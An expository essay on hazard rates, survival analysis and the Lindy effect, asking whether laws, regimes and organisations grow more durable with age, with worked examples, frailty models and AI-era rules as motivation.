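# Do institutions grow more durable with age? Hazard rates, the Lindy effect and the arrangements of the AI era

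## What a hazard rate is and what "more durable with age" means

A hazard rate is the rate at which things that have reached a given age end at that age. Demographers use hazard rates to study human deaths, and engineers use them to study machine failures. Political scientists and sociologists have adopted them to study laws, organisations, regimes, treaties and technical standards. All of these are arrangements, and an arrangement ends when it is reversed. Whether arrangements grow more durable with age now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because governments and companies are writing the first rules without knowing how hard those rules will be to remove later.

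A rule that has stood for ten years may be safer than a one-year-old rule, because it has outlived a couple of elections and people have organised their affairs around it, or less safe, because the circumstances it was written for have had longer to change. For landmark US laws, the evidence favours the younger rule. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), the political scientist Jordan Ragusa followed landmark laws that Congress enacted between 1951 and 2006 and recorded when later Congresses repealed provisions of them. The risk of repeal rose for about five two-year Congresses, peaking when a law was about ten years old, and then fell steadily for the rest of the law's life.

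### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that an arrangement lasts beyond age t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate, λ(t), is the probability that an arrangement still standing at age t is reversed within a very short interval after t, divided by the length of that interval. Suppose 1,000 rules begin together, 400 remain after thirty years, and 20 of those end in the following year. Those 20 are only 2% of the original rules, but the hazard that year was about 5% because it is calculated from the 400 rules still standing.

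Adding up the hazard from age 0 to age t gives the cumulative hazard, which Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, describes as "the sum of the risks you face". It fixes the chance of survival:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

Survival falls exponentially with cumulative hazard because each short interval removes a fraction of the rules that remain, so the surviving share is repeatedly multiplied by a number below one. Half the rules survive at a cumulative hazard of 0.69, and 37% survive at 1.

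"More durable with age" means that the hazard rate λ(t) is lower at higher ages. The share of institutions surviving falls with age even when they do become more durable, so a low share alone doesn't show that the hazard is falling or rising. For example, few rules last a century, but that could be true with a falling, level or rising hazard.

### Falling, level and rising risk

Suppose first that the hazard is 5% a year at every age. The cumulative hazard reaches 0.69 after 13.9 years, so that is the median lifetime. It is also the median time remaining for a rule that has already stood for ten years, or for a hundred. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this property memoryless and gives a radioactive particle as the standard example.

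If the hazard is 1/t, with t in years, the rate is 100% a year at age 1, 10% at age 10 and 1% at age 100. (The curve has to begin at some age above zero, because 1/t is infinite at zero.) At any age, a rule has a one in two chance of surviving to twice that age, a one in three chance of reaching three times that age and a one in four chance of reaching four times that age.

A rising hazard might start at 1% a year and double every ten years. Human mortality roughly follows this pattern. As Ord notes, the human hazard rises exponentially in later life, and after infancy a person's remaining life expectancy falls with each year of age.

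| Age reached | Median years left, hazard 5% a year | Median years left, hazard 1/t | Median years left, hazard 1% and doubling every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 1 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 10 | 17.7 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 20 | 11.4 |
| 40 | 13.9 | 40 | 3.8 |

"Hardening" does not mean "safe", because a hazard that falls with age can still be high. In the table, the hardening rule has a hazard of 10% a year at age 10, twice that of the memoryless rule. The rule that is wearing out has the lowest hazard for the first two decades.

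A hazard can also fall so fast that some arrangements never end. If the rate starts at 5% a year and halves every 14 years, the cumulative hazard over all future time is about 1, and some 36% of the rules stand forever. Rodríguez gives marriage as an everyday parallel, since some people never marry. A 1/t hazard falls slightly too slowly for this. Its cumulative hazard grows without limit, though very slowly, so every rule eventually ends, even though the average lifetime is infinite.

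Researchers usually test for these shapes by fitting a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard is proportional to age raised to the power k − 1, where k is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls with age if k is below 1 and rises with age if k is above 1 (Rocke, 2017, *Introduction to Survival Analysis*). The rise slows with age if k is between 1 and 2 and speeds up if k is above 2.

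Wars are a good example of a falling hazard rate, with peace as the event. According to Florida State University's *Stochastic Models of War Onset and Duration*, a set of lecture notes, the durations of wars between 1820 and 1949 fit a shape of about 0.66, so a war that has lasted twice as long as another is about a fifth less likely to end in the next month.

The same notes list nine "general wars" among the great powers, from the Thirty Years' War to the Second World War, to test whether the risk of a new one rises with the time since the last one began. Comparing the mean interval with the median gives a shape of 0.93, a falling hazard, while comparing the mean with the spread gives 1.14, a rising one. The methods disagree because the notes use a median of 31 years, read off a graph. The middle interval of the nine is 37 years, and with that figure the first method also gives a shape above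 1. Even so, nine intervals leave a standard error of about a quarter on the shape, too large to establish whether the hazard rises or falls.

Another limit of the method is that a Weibull hazard cannot change direction. Ragusa found that the risk of repeal rises for ten years and then falls, which no single shape parameter can describe. A study that reports a shape parameter below 1 and concludes that institutions grow more durable with age may therefore have missed an early period of rising risk.

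### One arrangement, a population, an observer

People who say that old institutions are safer may mean the hazard of one arrangement, the average hazard of the survivors in a population, or an observer's estimate of the hazard. These three quantities can change differently with age.

Suppose a parliament passes 200 rules, each with a constant hazard. A hundred are sturdy, with a hazard of 1% a year, and a hundred are fragile, with a hazard of 10%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After ten years, about 90 sturdy and 37 fragile rules remain, and the average is 3.6%. After thirty years, about 74 sturdy and 5 fragile rules remain, and the average is 1.6%. The average falls because fragile rules disappear faster, even though no rule has become more durable. Statisticians call unobserved differences in hazard like these frailty.

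The same arithmetic applies to an observer who is watching a single rule and cannot tell which kind it is. The observer should first estimate its hazard rate at 5.5%, then lower the estimate to 3.6% if the rule is still there after ten years. In Ord's terms, survival is evidence that a thing was robust all along, but it need not have caused the thing to become more robust. The Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer expected futures, can therefore appear even when nothing has become more durable.

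True age dependence means that an individual arrangement's hazard changes as it ages. A forecaster predicting which of two rules will last longer can use the observer's estimate without knowing the cause. But a legislator who works to protect a rule through its first decade, expecting it to be hard to remove afterwards, is relying on that rule's own hazard to fall. If the rule is a fragile one with a constant hazard of 10%, ten years of protection will keep it in place for those ten years but won't make it any harder to remove afterwards.

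Ord points out that one could tell the cases apart by inspecting each object closely or by running repeated experiments on a single object. For laws and states, such experiments are mostly infeasible and close inspection is hard.

### Age and the calendar

The risk of ending also depends on the date. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Biden had issued on 30 October 2023 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). It had lasted less than 15 months. The next day Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, on equal employment opportunity, which dated from 24 September 1965 (Federal Register, 2025) and had stood for 59 years. A change of government ended both orders, and the older one's age did not protect it.

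Repeals by Congress cluster in the same way. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes Ragusa and Nate Birkhead's record of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. The repeals spike when a unified party returns to the majority after a long time out of it. In the earlier study of landmark laws, divided party control lowered the estimated hazard of repeal by 25%, and continued control of at least one chamber by the enacting party lowered it by 20%. Neither condition depends on the law's age. A war or a new technology can raise the risk for old and young arrangements alike.

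The timing of elections can even create what looks like an age effect. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump says he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day back in office. None was more than four years old, because Biden had been president for only four years. Someone who pooled many such handovers would find a higher hazard in an order's first years than later. That pattern would come from the dates of elections and from new presidents' interest in undoing their predecessors' work, but it might be mistaken for evidence that orders become more durable with age.

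To separate the effect of age from that of the calendar year, a researcher has to compare old and young arrangements in the same year, and arrangements of the same age in different years. The separation is never complete, because age is the current year minus the year of origin. If rules from the 1960s were better drafted than later ones, they will look more durable in any given year, and a researcher has to assume something about how rules from different years of origin differ before attributing that durability to age.

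### Estimating a hazard when some rules are still standing

Most arrangements worth studying haven't ended yet. If a rule is still in force when observation stops, its lifetime is right-censored, meaning we know only that it exceeds the time observed. Leaving such cases out would be a serious mistake, because they are the long-lived ones.

Five invented rules show how the estimate works, with observation stopping at the start of 2026.

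| Rule | Year of origin | Outcome | Years observed | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1996 | Repeal in 1999 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1998 | Repeal in 2010 | 12 | 1 |
| C | 2006 | Still standing | 20 | 0 |
| D | 2011 | Still standing | 15 | 0 |
| E | 2016 | Still standing | 10 | 0 |

If the hazard is constant, the best estimate is the number of reversals divided by the total time observed, as Rodríguez derives in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*. The estimate is the hazard that makes the product of the rules' probabilities largest. For a rule that ended, that probability is the chance of lasting as long as it did and then ending, while for a rule still standing it is only the chance of lasting this long. The result here is 2 reversals over 60 years, or 3.3% a year. Counting only the two repealed rules would give an average life of 7.5 years and a hazard of 13% a year, which is four times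 too high.

The estimate is very uncertain, since two reversals in 60 years are compatible with hazards from roughly 0.4% to 12% a year. Rodríguez's variance formula, the number of reversals divided by the square of total time, gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

The estimate also assumes that risk does not depend on age, which is the point in dispute. We can test this by splitting the observed time into age bands. The five rules spent a combined 43 years below the age of ten, with one reversal, a hazard of 2.3% a year. They spent 17 years above it, also with one reversal, a hazard of 5.9% a year. The rise in hazard is only weak evidence of ageing, because each band contains a single reversal.

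The method works only if two conditions hold. First, whether a rule is censored must be unrelated to its chances of surviving, which fails if, say, an archive stops tracking rules once officials have quietly given up enforcing them. Second, the record must not leave out rules that ended before it began, a gap statisticians call left truncation.

### What counts as the end

Columbia University's *Time-To-Event Data Analysis* advises researchers to define the target event, when the clock starts, the time scale and how cases leave observation before estimating anything. For political arrangements, the target event is often the hardest of these to define, and the choice of event can change the answer.

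Ragusa counted a law as repealed once Congress had formally repealed at least one of its provisions. For the 2010 health care law, which Ragusa guessed had about 1,300 provisions, this gave an estimated 52% to 69% chance of some repeal in a single Congress, depending on who held power. Ragusa attributed these high figures largely to the law's size and thought full repeal unlikely. So the finding that risk peaks at ten years applies to the repeal of at least one provision, and the risk of full repeal might follow a different curve. Similarly, an order of July 2014 amended the 1965 employment order, so a study that treats amendment as reversal would record the 1965 order as lasting 48 years at most.

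The end event can also be the point at which a decision stops making a difference. In *How long do policy changes matter* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 policies that had narrowly passed or narrowly failed in US state referendums since 1900. After a century, just under 80% of those that barely passed were in place, but so were just under 40% of those that barely failed, because many of them passed later. If the end event is the policy's absence, the 80% figure corresponds to an average hazard of about 0.2% a year (somewhat more if some policies were repealed and then restored). If it is the loss of the difference the vote made, the gap of about 40 percentage points corresponds to about 0.9% a year. Freitas-Groff also found that this difference faded much more slowly in the later decades, so a constant rate would understate how much of it remains after two centuries.

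For governments, the event being timed could be a leader's exit, a regime's fall or a state's disappearance. Francisco Franco's rule over Spain ended with his death in 1975, after 36 years. His regime outlasted him by about two years, and the Spanish state still exists. The hazard rates for these events can also change in different directions with age. A leader's hazard of exit must eventually rise because leaders grow old, whatever has happened to their grip on power, but a regime that can replace its leaders has no such biological limit.

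## The Lindy effect: how survival becomes evidence of durability

Observers often know only how long an arrangement has lasted. The Lindy effect is the best-known way to use that age to forecast how much longer it will last. It is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss show-business news. In "Lindy's Law", a 1964 article in *The New Republic*, Albert Goldman described their theory that a comedian has a fixed stock of material. A comedian with a weekly television programme would use it up and disappear, while one who appeared only occasionally might work into old age. On this theory, a long run of past shows means fewer future ones, which is almost the reverse of what the name means today.

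The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reversed the idea in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982), writing that a person's collected works will on average continue for as long again. In *Antifragile* (2012), the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb extended it to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan, and described such things as ageing in reverse. In a passage that Ord quotes, Taleb expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives the next decade, for another fifty after that. Taleb adds that each year of survival doubles the remaining life expectancy, but in his example each year adds only one year.

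### Broad and narrow versions

In the broad version of the Lindy effect, expected remaining life rises with age, however slowly or quickly. Any hazard rate that keeps falling will produce this effect. In the narrow versions, remaining life equals present age, with "remaining life" meaning the mean in some versions and the median in others.

Both narrow versions require a Pareto distribution, in which S(t), the chance of lasting beyond age t, is proportional to 1/t^α and the hazard is α/t. To see why, suppose mean remaining life at age t is always a·t. Mean remaining life is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t), so that area must equal a·t·S(t). Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives a hazard of (1 + 1/a)/t, so α is 1 + 1/a. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, adapts this derivation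 from Iddo Eliazar's 2017 work.

The exponent α is 2 if the mean remaining life equals the age, and 1 if the median does, which gives the 1/t hazard of the previous section. With an exponent of 2, a ten-year-old rule has a hazard of 20% a year, a mean of ten years left and a median of only about four. With an exponent of 1, the median is ten years and the mean is infinite, so the two versions can't both be true of the same things. Taleb (2011), in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, calls an exponent of 2 reasonable and gives the example of a ten-year-old technology that can expect another ten years. Ord prefers the median, partly because an infinite mean depends entirely on lifetimes far longer than any on record. A new kind of event that cut off the longest lifetimes would change the mean completely and the median much less.

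Some lifetimes fit only the broad version of the Lindy effect. The wars in the previous section have a falling hazard (Weibull shape 0.66), but among long wars, doubling a war's age lengthens the median time remaining by only about a quarter.

One argument for a proportional forecast needs no data. If we know only how old something is, our forecast of how much longer it will last should be the same whether we count in months or in years, and only forecasts that are a fixed multiple of the age meet this condition. Urenda, Aguilar and colleagues prove this in a few lines in *Fuzzy Techniques, Laplace Indeterminacy Principle, and Maximum Entropy Approach Explain Lindy Effect*. The argument does not determine the multiple, which has to come from other assumptions. Muñoz and Otaola, in *e por x*, model ignorance differently and expect a total duration of e (about 2.72) times the present age, which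 leaves about 1.72 times the present age still to come.

### A constant hazard of unknown size

In the previous section, an observer who couldn't tell a sturdy rule from a fragile one lowered their estimate of the hazard the longer the rule survived. Ord generalizes this to a constant but unknown hazard that could have any value within a range.

Call the hazard r. If we knew r, the chance of lasting beyond age t would be e^(−rt) . Suppose instead that every value of r from 0 up to some maximum K is equally likely. The chance of survival is then the average of e^(−rt) over all those values:

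S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−rt) dr = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

As t grows, e^(−Kt) becomes negligible and the average approaches 1/(Kt), a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1. Doubling the age then halves the chance of surviving to it. The median remaining life therefore equals the current age, even though every curve in the average is memoryless.

With a maximum hazard of 20% a year, the estimates run as follows.

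| Age reached | Estimated hazard per year | Median years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8 |
| 10 | 6.9% | 13 |
| 25 | 3.9% | 25 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 50 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 |

The estimate falls, even though r itself does not change, because survival is evidence against high hazards. A rule with a hazard of 1% a year has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 0.7% for a rule with a hazard of 10%. If the two hazards were equally likely at the start, the lower one is ninety times as likely as the higher one once the rule has survived fifty years.

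Ord therefore separates an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in recorded lifetimes and which data can refute, from an epistemic one, which is a property of someone's estimates. Lifetimes can't directly refute the epistemic effect, so one can only ask whether the prior was sensible. A prior that treats a hazard of 0.01% a year as no less likely than one of 10% is a substantial assumption to make about a law.

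Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked out a version with separate trials by 1814. He wanted to know the probability that the sun would fail to rise tomorrow, given that it had risen on each of n days. The observed failure rate is zero, but nobody can be certain of the sunrise. Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back, with every possible fraction of black balls equally likely at the start. The chance of drawing n white balls in a row is then 1/(n + 1), and the chance of drawing n + 1 is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next ball is white, and so 1/(n + 2) that it is black. If a rule faces one draw a year, its chance of being reversed in the next year is 1 in 12 after ten years and 1 in 52 after fifty. The median remaining run is about as long as the run so far, even though the contents of the urn never change.

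### Objects that wear out

The same result holds for many objects that are getting worse. Suppose the hazard is r·t^β, where β sets how fast it rises with age. The scale r is again unknown, with every value from 0 to K equally likely. The cumulative hazard is r·t^(β+1)/(β + 1). After averaging over r as before, the chance of survival for large t is proportional to 1/t^(β+1). This is a Pareto curve with exponent β + 1, so the observer's estimated hazard is (β + 1)/t, which falls with age.

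If β = 1, each object's hazard doubles between the ages of 10 and 20, while the observer's estimate halves from 20% a year to 10%, once the formula has approached its long-run form. The exponent here is 2, as in Taleb's notes, so the rule that average remaining life equals current age could hold even among things that are all wearing out. Faster wear shortens the forecast. With β = 9, the median remaining life is only 7% of the object's age, though it still grows as the object gets older.

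The effect disappears under either of two conditions. The first is that the hazard rate r is known to exceed some positive number. Survival then can't lower the estimate of r below that number, and the curve eventually becomes an ordinary exponential. In the previous section's example of a parliament's rules, the sturdiest rules had a hazard of 1% a year. Someone who knew this would never estimate a rule's median remaining life at more than 69 years, even if the rule had already stood for three centuries.

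The other condition is a hazard that rises exponentially. If each object's hazard doubles every ten years, the averaged survival curve eventually halves every ten years, and the median time remaining settles at ten years whatever the age. If the hazard rises faster than exponentially, the median time remaining shrinks with age. Human mortality rises exponentially from about the age of 35, as Richmond and Roehner note in *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law* (2015).

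### Gott's argument and its tests

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, reached the same forecast without mentioning hazards. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's life. That gave a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of its life, when it had between a third of its age and three times its age still to go, or between 2⅔ and 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years later. The same argument gives a 95% chance that something's future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past, and even odds that its future will be longer than its past. Gott calls his assumption, that we don't observe things at special times, the Copernican principle.

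Gott tested the 95% range on things that existed on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his argument. Of the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays then running, 42 had closed by 2016, all within their predicted ranges. For the 313 world leaders then in power, Gott (2007) reported a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still open.

The formula produces very wide ranges. In 1993, three mathematicians at the University of Southampton used it to forecast how much longer Britain's Conservatives, who had governed for 14 years, would stay in power. Gott reports that they predicted between 4.3 months and 546 years, and that the party lost power 3.5 years later.

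More importantly, the tests would have succeeded whatever the pattern of lifetimes. A random moment falls in the middle 95% of a lifetime 95% of the time, for plays, leaders or anything else. Gott also applied the method to actuarial tables and found that 96% of people could expect to die within the predicted ranges, even though a person's expected remaining life shrinks with age. So the method's success with plays and leaders is not evidence that either group shows the Lindy effect.

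In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Caves (2008) argues that Gott's rule fails once the forecaster knows the present age. If all we know about a dog is that it is alive, it is equally likely to be in the first or the second half of its life. Once we know that it is twelve, we should look at how many twelve-year-old dogs reach twenty-four. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten that it would not reach twice its age, giving Gott odds of two to one. By Gott's rule the six bets were worth an expected $3,000 to Gott, but he declined them. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

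Gott's second argument is Bayesian. It starts with a prior probability density proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime, so a lifetime of one to ten years is as likely as one of ten to a hundred. The longer a thing lasts in total, the less likely a random visit is to find it at exactly its present age, so Gott multiplies by a further 1/T. The result, 1/T², is the Pareto curve with exponent 1. Caves objects that a random visitor is also more likely to come across long-lived things, in proportion to T, and that this cancels Gott's extra factor. That leaves the original prior with lifetimes shorter than the present age removed. If the prior is 1/T, the remaining probabilities add up to infinity and give no forecast. To get Gott's rule, one has to start from a prior of 1/T², which amounts to assuming the narrow Lindy effect.

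Caves accepts that assumption when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale, but finds that most human institutions have one. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1908, and Gott's rule gave even odds of another 99 years without a win. If each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability of such a wait would be 3.5%, and players' careers and the time between changes of owner are much shorter than a century. The Cubs won in 2016. Ord is more sympathetic to Gott's Bayesian argument and calls it remarkable, but agrees that it depends on knowing nothing else at all.

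Ord also explains how a forecast can pass Gott's tests and still be poor. Suppose a forecaster estimates, in every year of a person's life, that the years remaining equal the years already lived. For someone who dies at 80, the estimate is too low for the first forty years and too high for the last forty. The same split holds for every lifetime, so exactly half the estimates across a whole population are too low and half are too high, and in that sense the method is perfectly calibrated. But for the person who dies at 80, the estimate is forty years too low at age 20 and forty years too high at 60, and the average error over their life is forty years. Estimates from a life table are also too low half the time, but their average error is much smaller. The two methods agree only if lifetimes follow the Pareto curve with exponent 1.

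### Taleb's random walk

In the 2021 manuscript "Lindy as Distance from an Absorbing Barrier", Taleb proposed a mechanism in which every object starts with the same robustness, which then drifts up and down at random. The object ends when its robustness first hits a minimum level. According to Ord, this gives survival times with a Pareto exponent of 1/2 and a median remaining life of three times the present age, a much stronger Lindy effect than Laplace's or Gott's.

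Here a typical old survivor is sturdier than it was at the start because its random path has taken it away from the barrier. Its age didn't cause this, and its next step is as likely to be down as up. But if robustness tends to decline, even slowly, the hazard eventually settles at a constant level and the Lindy effect fades.

The threefold rule also fails for young objects. An object that starts well above the barrier needs time to reach it, so the hazard begins near zero, climbs to a peak and then falls. Aalen's *Understanding the shape of the hazard rate* notes this pattern in divorce when arguing for such models, and the repeal of landmark US laws follows it too. Random changes in a law's political support could therefore produce the rise and fall in risk, even if the law never passes through a dangerous phase and then becomes entrenched. Ragusa's repeal data alone can't show whether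 they did.

### Do lasting things grow sturdier?

Taleb's forecast that old non-perishable things will tend to outlast new ones is compatible with all of these mechanisms. *Antifragile* gives a more specific explanation, that some things gain strength from shocks and their long survival indicates this. Ord replies that fragile things can be Lindy too, because an unknown hazard produces the effect even if the hazard is constant or rising. A mixed population of fragile and sturdy things can also produce it. Taleb comes close to conceding this when he remarks that "those technologies that were prone to aging are already dead". On that explanation, the pattern arises because weak technologies have been removed, and no technology needs to have improved.

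Ord also argues that the line between perishable and non-perishable things does not mark where the Lindy effect applies. Many insects, frogs and grasses are perishable, yet their death rates fall over much of their lives because so many die very young. Taleb suggests that the effect holds at every level of detail, but it does not. Radioactive isotopes show it when taken together, though no single isotope does.

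Recent data on stored facts illustrate Ord's point. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) examines knowledge graphs, databases that record facts as links between entities, and finds that the hazard of a fact being superseded falls with age over most of the observed range of lifetimes. Database entries don't toughen with use, and the paper attributes the shape of the lifetime distribution to differences between the entities that the facts describe.

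Surviving a shock can even do harm. In *Does America's survival mean that it's a resilient country?* (2014), the economist Noah Smith compares two kinds of country. One has a fixed but unknown chance of collapsing at each shock, so each survival should improve our estimate of its prospects. The other can absorb only a limited number of shocks, perhaps because each crisis leaves behind bureaucracies and interest groups that make the next one harder to handle. If that limit is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, a country that has survived 20 shocks can expect to fall at about the 60th, 40 shocks later. One that has survived 80 can expect to fall at about the 90th, only 10 later. Surviving the 60 additional shocks raises the estimated limit by only about 30. The comedians at Lindy's had the same theory about television appearances. A prior that gave more weight to very high limits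 would make the forecast improve with survival.

Ord's reply leaves open the possibility that some institutions grow sturdier with age. A government may well learn from a crisis, but its long survival alone is weak evidence that it has. Taleb's explanation needs evidence that the institution itself has changed, such as a better response to its second banking crisis than to its first.

### Forecasting from known lifetimes

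If records exist for similar things, the forecast should be based on them. The chance of lasting another x years is S(t + x)/S(t), the proportion of those reaching the present age t that go on to reach t + x. Age then only determines which part of the survival curve applies. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) estimates that people over 110 have a 50% chance of surviving each further year, whatever their age. A 110-year-old therefore has about a one in a million chance of living another twenty years, whereas Gott's rule would give even odds of living another 110.

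The more evidence is already on record, the less a single survival should change the estimate. The five invented rules in the previous section had two reversals in 60 years of observation, a hazard of 3.3% a year. If a sixth rule shares their hazard and has stood for ten years, the estimate drops to 2 in 70, or 2.9%. If the record were instead 200 reversals in 6,000 years, the same ten years would leave the estimate at 3.3%. A rule's age matters more when the rules in a class have different hazards, because age helps to show which kind of rule it is, but the size of the adjustment should then be based on the records.

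Ragusa found that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years, whereas the Lindy effect implies that it falls with age. A landmark law on its fifth anniversary is therefore more likely to lose a provision in the next Congress than it was when new.

Caves observes that even good records may matter less than current news. On 19 January 2025, President Biden's executive order on AI was 447 days old. By Gott's rule, the chance that it would end within a day was 1 in 448. But a president from the other party was due to take office the next day, and that was far more useful to a forecaster than the order's age.

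## How selection and missing data make risk appear to fall

As with the parliament's 200 rules, a population's average hazard can fall with age just because its fragile members disappear first. Records also tend to miss arrangements that ended early, which makes young ones look safer than they were. Researchers have a standard correction for these missing failures, but it is much harder to tell whether the average falls because fragile members have gone or because each member's own hazard falls with age.

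### Two groups with constant risk

A hypothetical cohort of 1,000 arrangements begins in the same year. Half are fragile, with a constant hazard of 20% a year, and half are sturdy, with a constant hazard of 1%.

| Year | Fragile remaining | Sturdy remaining | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 184 | 476 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 68 | 452 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 9 | 409 | 1.4% |
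| 30 | 1 | 370 | 1.1% |

The average hazard falls by more than 85% in twenty years, even though no arrangement becomes safer. Fragile arrangements account for about 95% of the reversals in the first year, so the sturdy share of the survivors rises quickly. By year 20, only 2% of the survivors are fragile, and the average hazard has almost fallen to the sturdy group's 1%, the lowest it can go.

The speed of the fall depends on how unequal the hazards are. *Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) explains that the population hazard changes at a rate equal to the average change in the individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards among the survivors. Here the individual hazards don't change, and the variance at the start is 0.095 squared, or about 0.009, so the average falls by 0.9 percentage points a year. If every arrangement's own hazard were rising by half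 a percentage point a year, the average would still fall at first, by 0.4 points a year.

Sorting can also produce a hazard that rises and then falls. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives an example in which 95% of a cohort has a hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily, and the other 5% is immune. If the rise is 0.2 percentage points a year, the cohort's hazard climbs to about 6.4% around year 44 and then declines, because immune members make up a growing share of the survivors. Divorce rates rise and fall in this way, but Vaupel and Yashin point out that individual marriages need not be shakiest after a few years. The risk of repeal for landmark US laws, which peaks at about ten years, could have the same explanation if most of the laws become steadily more vulnerable and a few are safe from repeal. The political scientist Milan Svolik uses a similar split in his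 model of democracies, in which some will never break down.

### The gamma-frailty formula

Most real populations contain more than two kinds of member. The demographers Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed methods for populations whose members differ in their prospects of a long life. They let frailty vary continuously according to a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers that can be lopsided or nearly bell-shaped. If each individual's hazard is constant, the population hazard at age t is

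m / (1 + v·m·t)

where m is the mean hazard at the start and v is the squared coefficient of variation, meaning the variance of the hazards divided by the square of their mean. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, set this case beside several in which the individual hazards rise or fall.

The product m·t is the cumulative hazard that an arrangement of average frailty would have faced by age t. The population hazard starts at m and falls as m·t grows, faster when the arrangements differ more in frailty. If they are all alike, v is 0 and the hazard stays at m. If v is 1 and m is 10% a year, the hazard falls to 5% after ten years and 3.3% after twenty. If m is instead 1% a year, the hazard takes a century to halve, because frail arrangements leave the population only when they are reversed, and few are reversed each year.

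At high ages the formula approaches 1/(v·t), so the starting level m no longer matters. If v is 1, this is the 1/t hazard of the Lindy effect, which Ord derived for an observer watching a single object with an unknown hazard.

How fast the population hazard falls depends heavily on the shape of the frailty distribution, even when its mean and variance are fixed. The two-group cohort has a mean hazard of 10.5% and a v of about 0.82. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance gives a population hazard of 5.6% at year 10 and 3.9% at year 20, compared with 3.5% and 1.4% for the two groups. The gamma population's hazard stays higher because it contains many arrangements of intermediate frailty, which last long enough to keep the average up.

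Vaupel and Yashin made a similar comparison among smooth distributions, with the variance of relative risk set at 1. Once only 5% of a population is left, the hazard of someone whose relative risk was average at the start is 20 times the population's hazard under a gamma distribution, but only about four times under a log-normal one. Nobody observes frailty directly, so a researcher who corrects a survival curve for it has to assume a distribution, and the size of the correction can depend mainly on that assumption.

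### Early failures that never enter the record

Left truncation is a problem with the records. Suppose the 1,000 arrangements are organisations, and a government register lists an organisation only when it reaches ten employees, which always happens at age five. About 340 of the organisations fail before then and are never listed. The register lists the other 660, of which 520 reach age ten. That is 79% of the listed organisations, but only 52% of all 1,000.

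An organisation had to survive its first five years to be listed. A researcher who counts those years as time at risk will find about 3,300 organisation-years with no failures and conclude that young organisations face no risk. This bias makes survival look too high and early risk too low, so it can hide a hazard that falls with age or even make it appear to rise.

Starting the clock at the date of registration does not solve the problem, because it leaves out the period before registration, when the hazard falls most steeply. The hazard in the first recorded year would be about 6%, compared with a true hazard of 10.5% at founding.

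The usual correction is delayed entry, in which the researcher counts an organisation as at risk only from the age at which observation began. An organisation founded in 1990 that entered the register in 2000 contributes nothing to the estimates for ages below ten. When another organisation fails at age four, the researcher divides by the number under observation at that age, which excludes the one from 1990. For the imaginary register, this removes the 3,300 failure-free years and gives an accurate hazard from age five onwards.

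Adjusting for delayed entry cannot recover the hazard before age five, because the register contains no observations of organisations at those ages. Estimating early risk requires following at least some organisations from a very young age and having their true starting dates, which registers often lack.

Yang and Aldrich (2012), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, measured how late American startups enter such records. The average venture was 18 months old when it registered with a government agency, 27 months old when it joined a trade association and 62 months old when it appeared in the listings of Dun and Bradstreet, a credit-information company. Many were never listed, and ventures with a Dun and Bradstreet listing had only 39% of the hazard of those without one. Correcting for left truncation made the most difference before month 40, when estimated survival dropped steeply with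 the correction but barely declined without it.

### Following ventures from the first step

To see the earliest failures, researchers have to find organisations before they appear in any register. In *"The liability of newness" revisited*, Yang and Aldrich (2017) used a survey of founders instead of firms. Interviewers screened 31,845 American adults in 2005, recruited 1,214 who were trying to start a business, and followed up every year until 2011. Yang and Aldrich dropped cases with no activity, with missing data or with a start more than five years before the screening, which left 1,030 ventures.

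Yang and Aldrich measured each venture's duration from when a founder first acted on the idea, such as by writing a plan or buying materials, until the founder gave up and nobody else was carrying on. They treated the venture as still alive when the founder left, with its later fate unknown, if others were carrying on. They also used delayed entry, because most of the ventures had been going for some months before the first interview.

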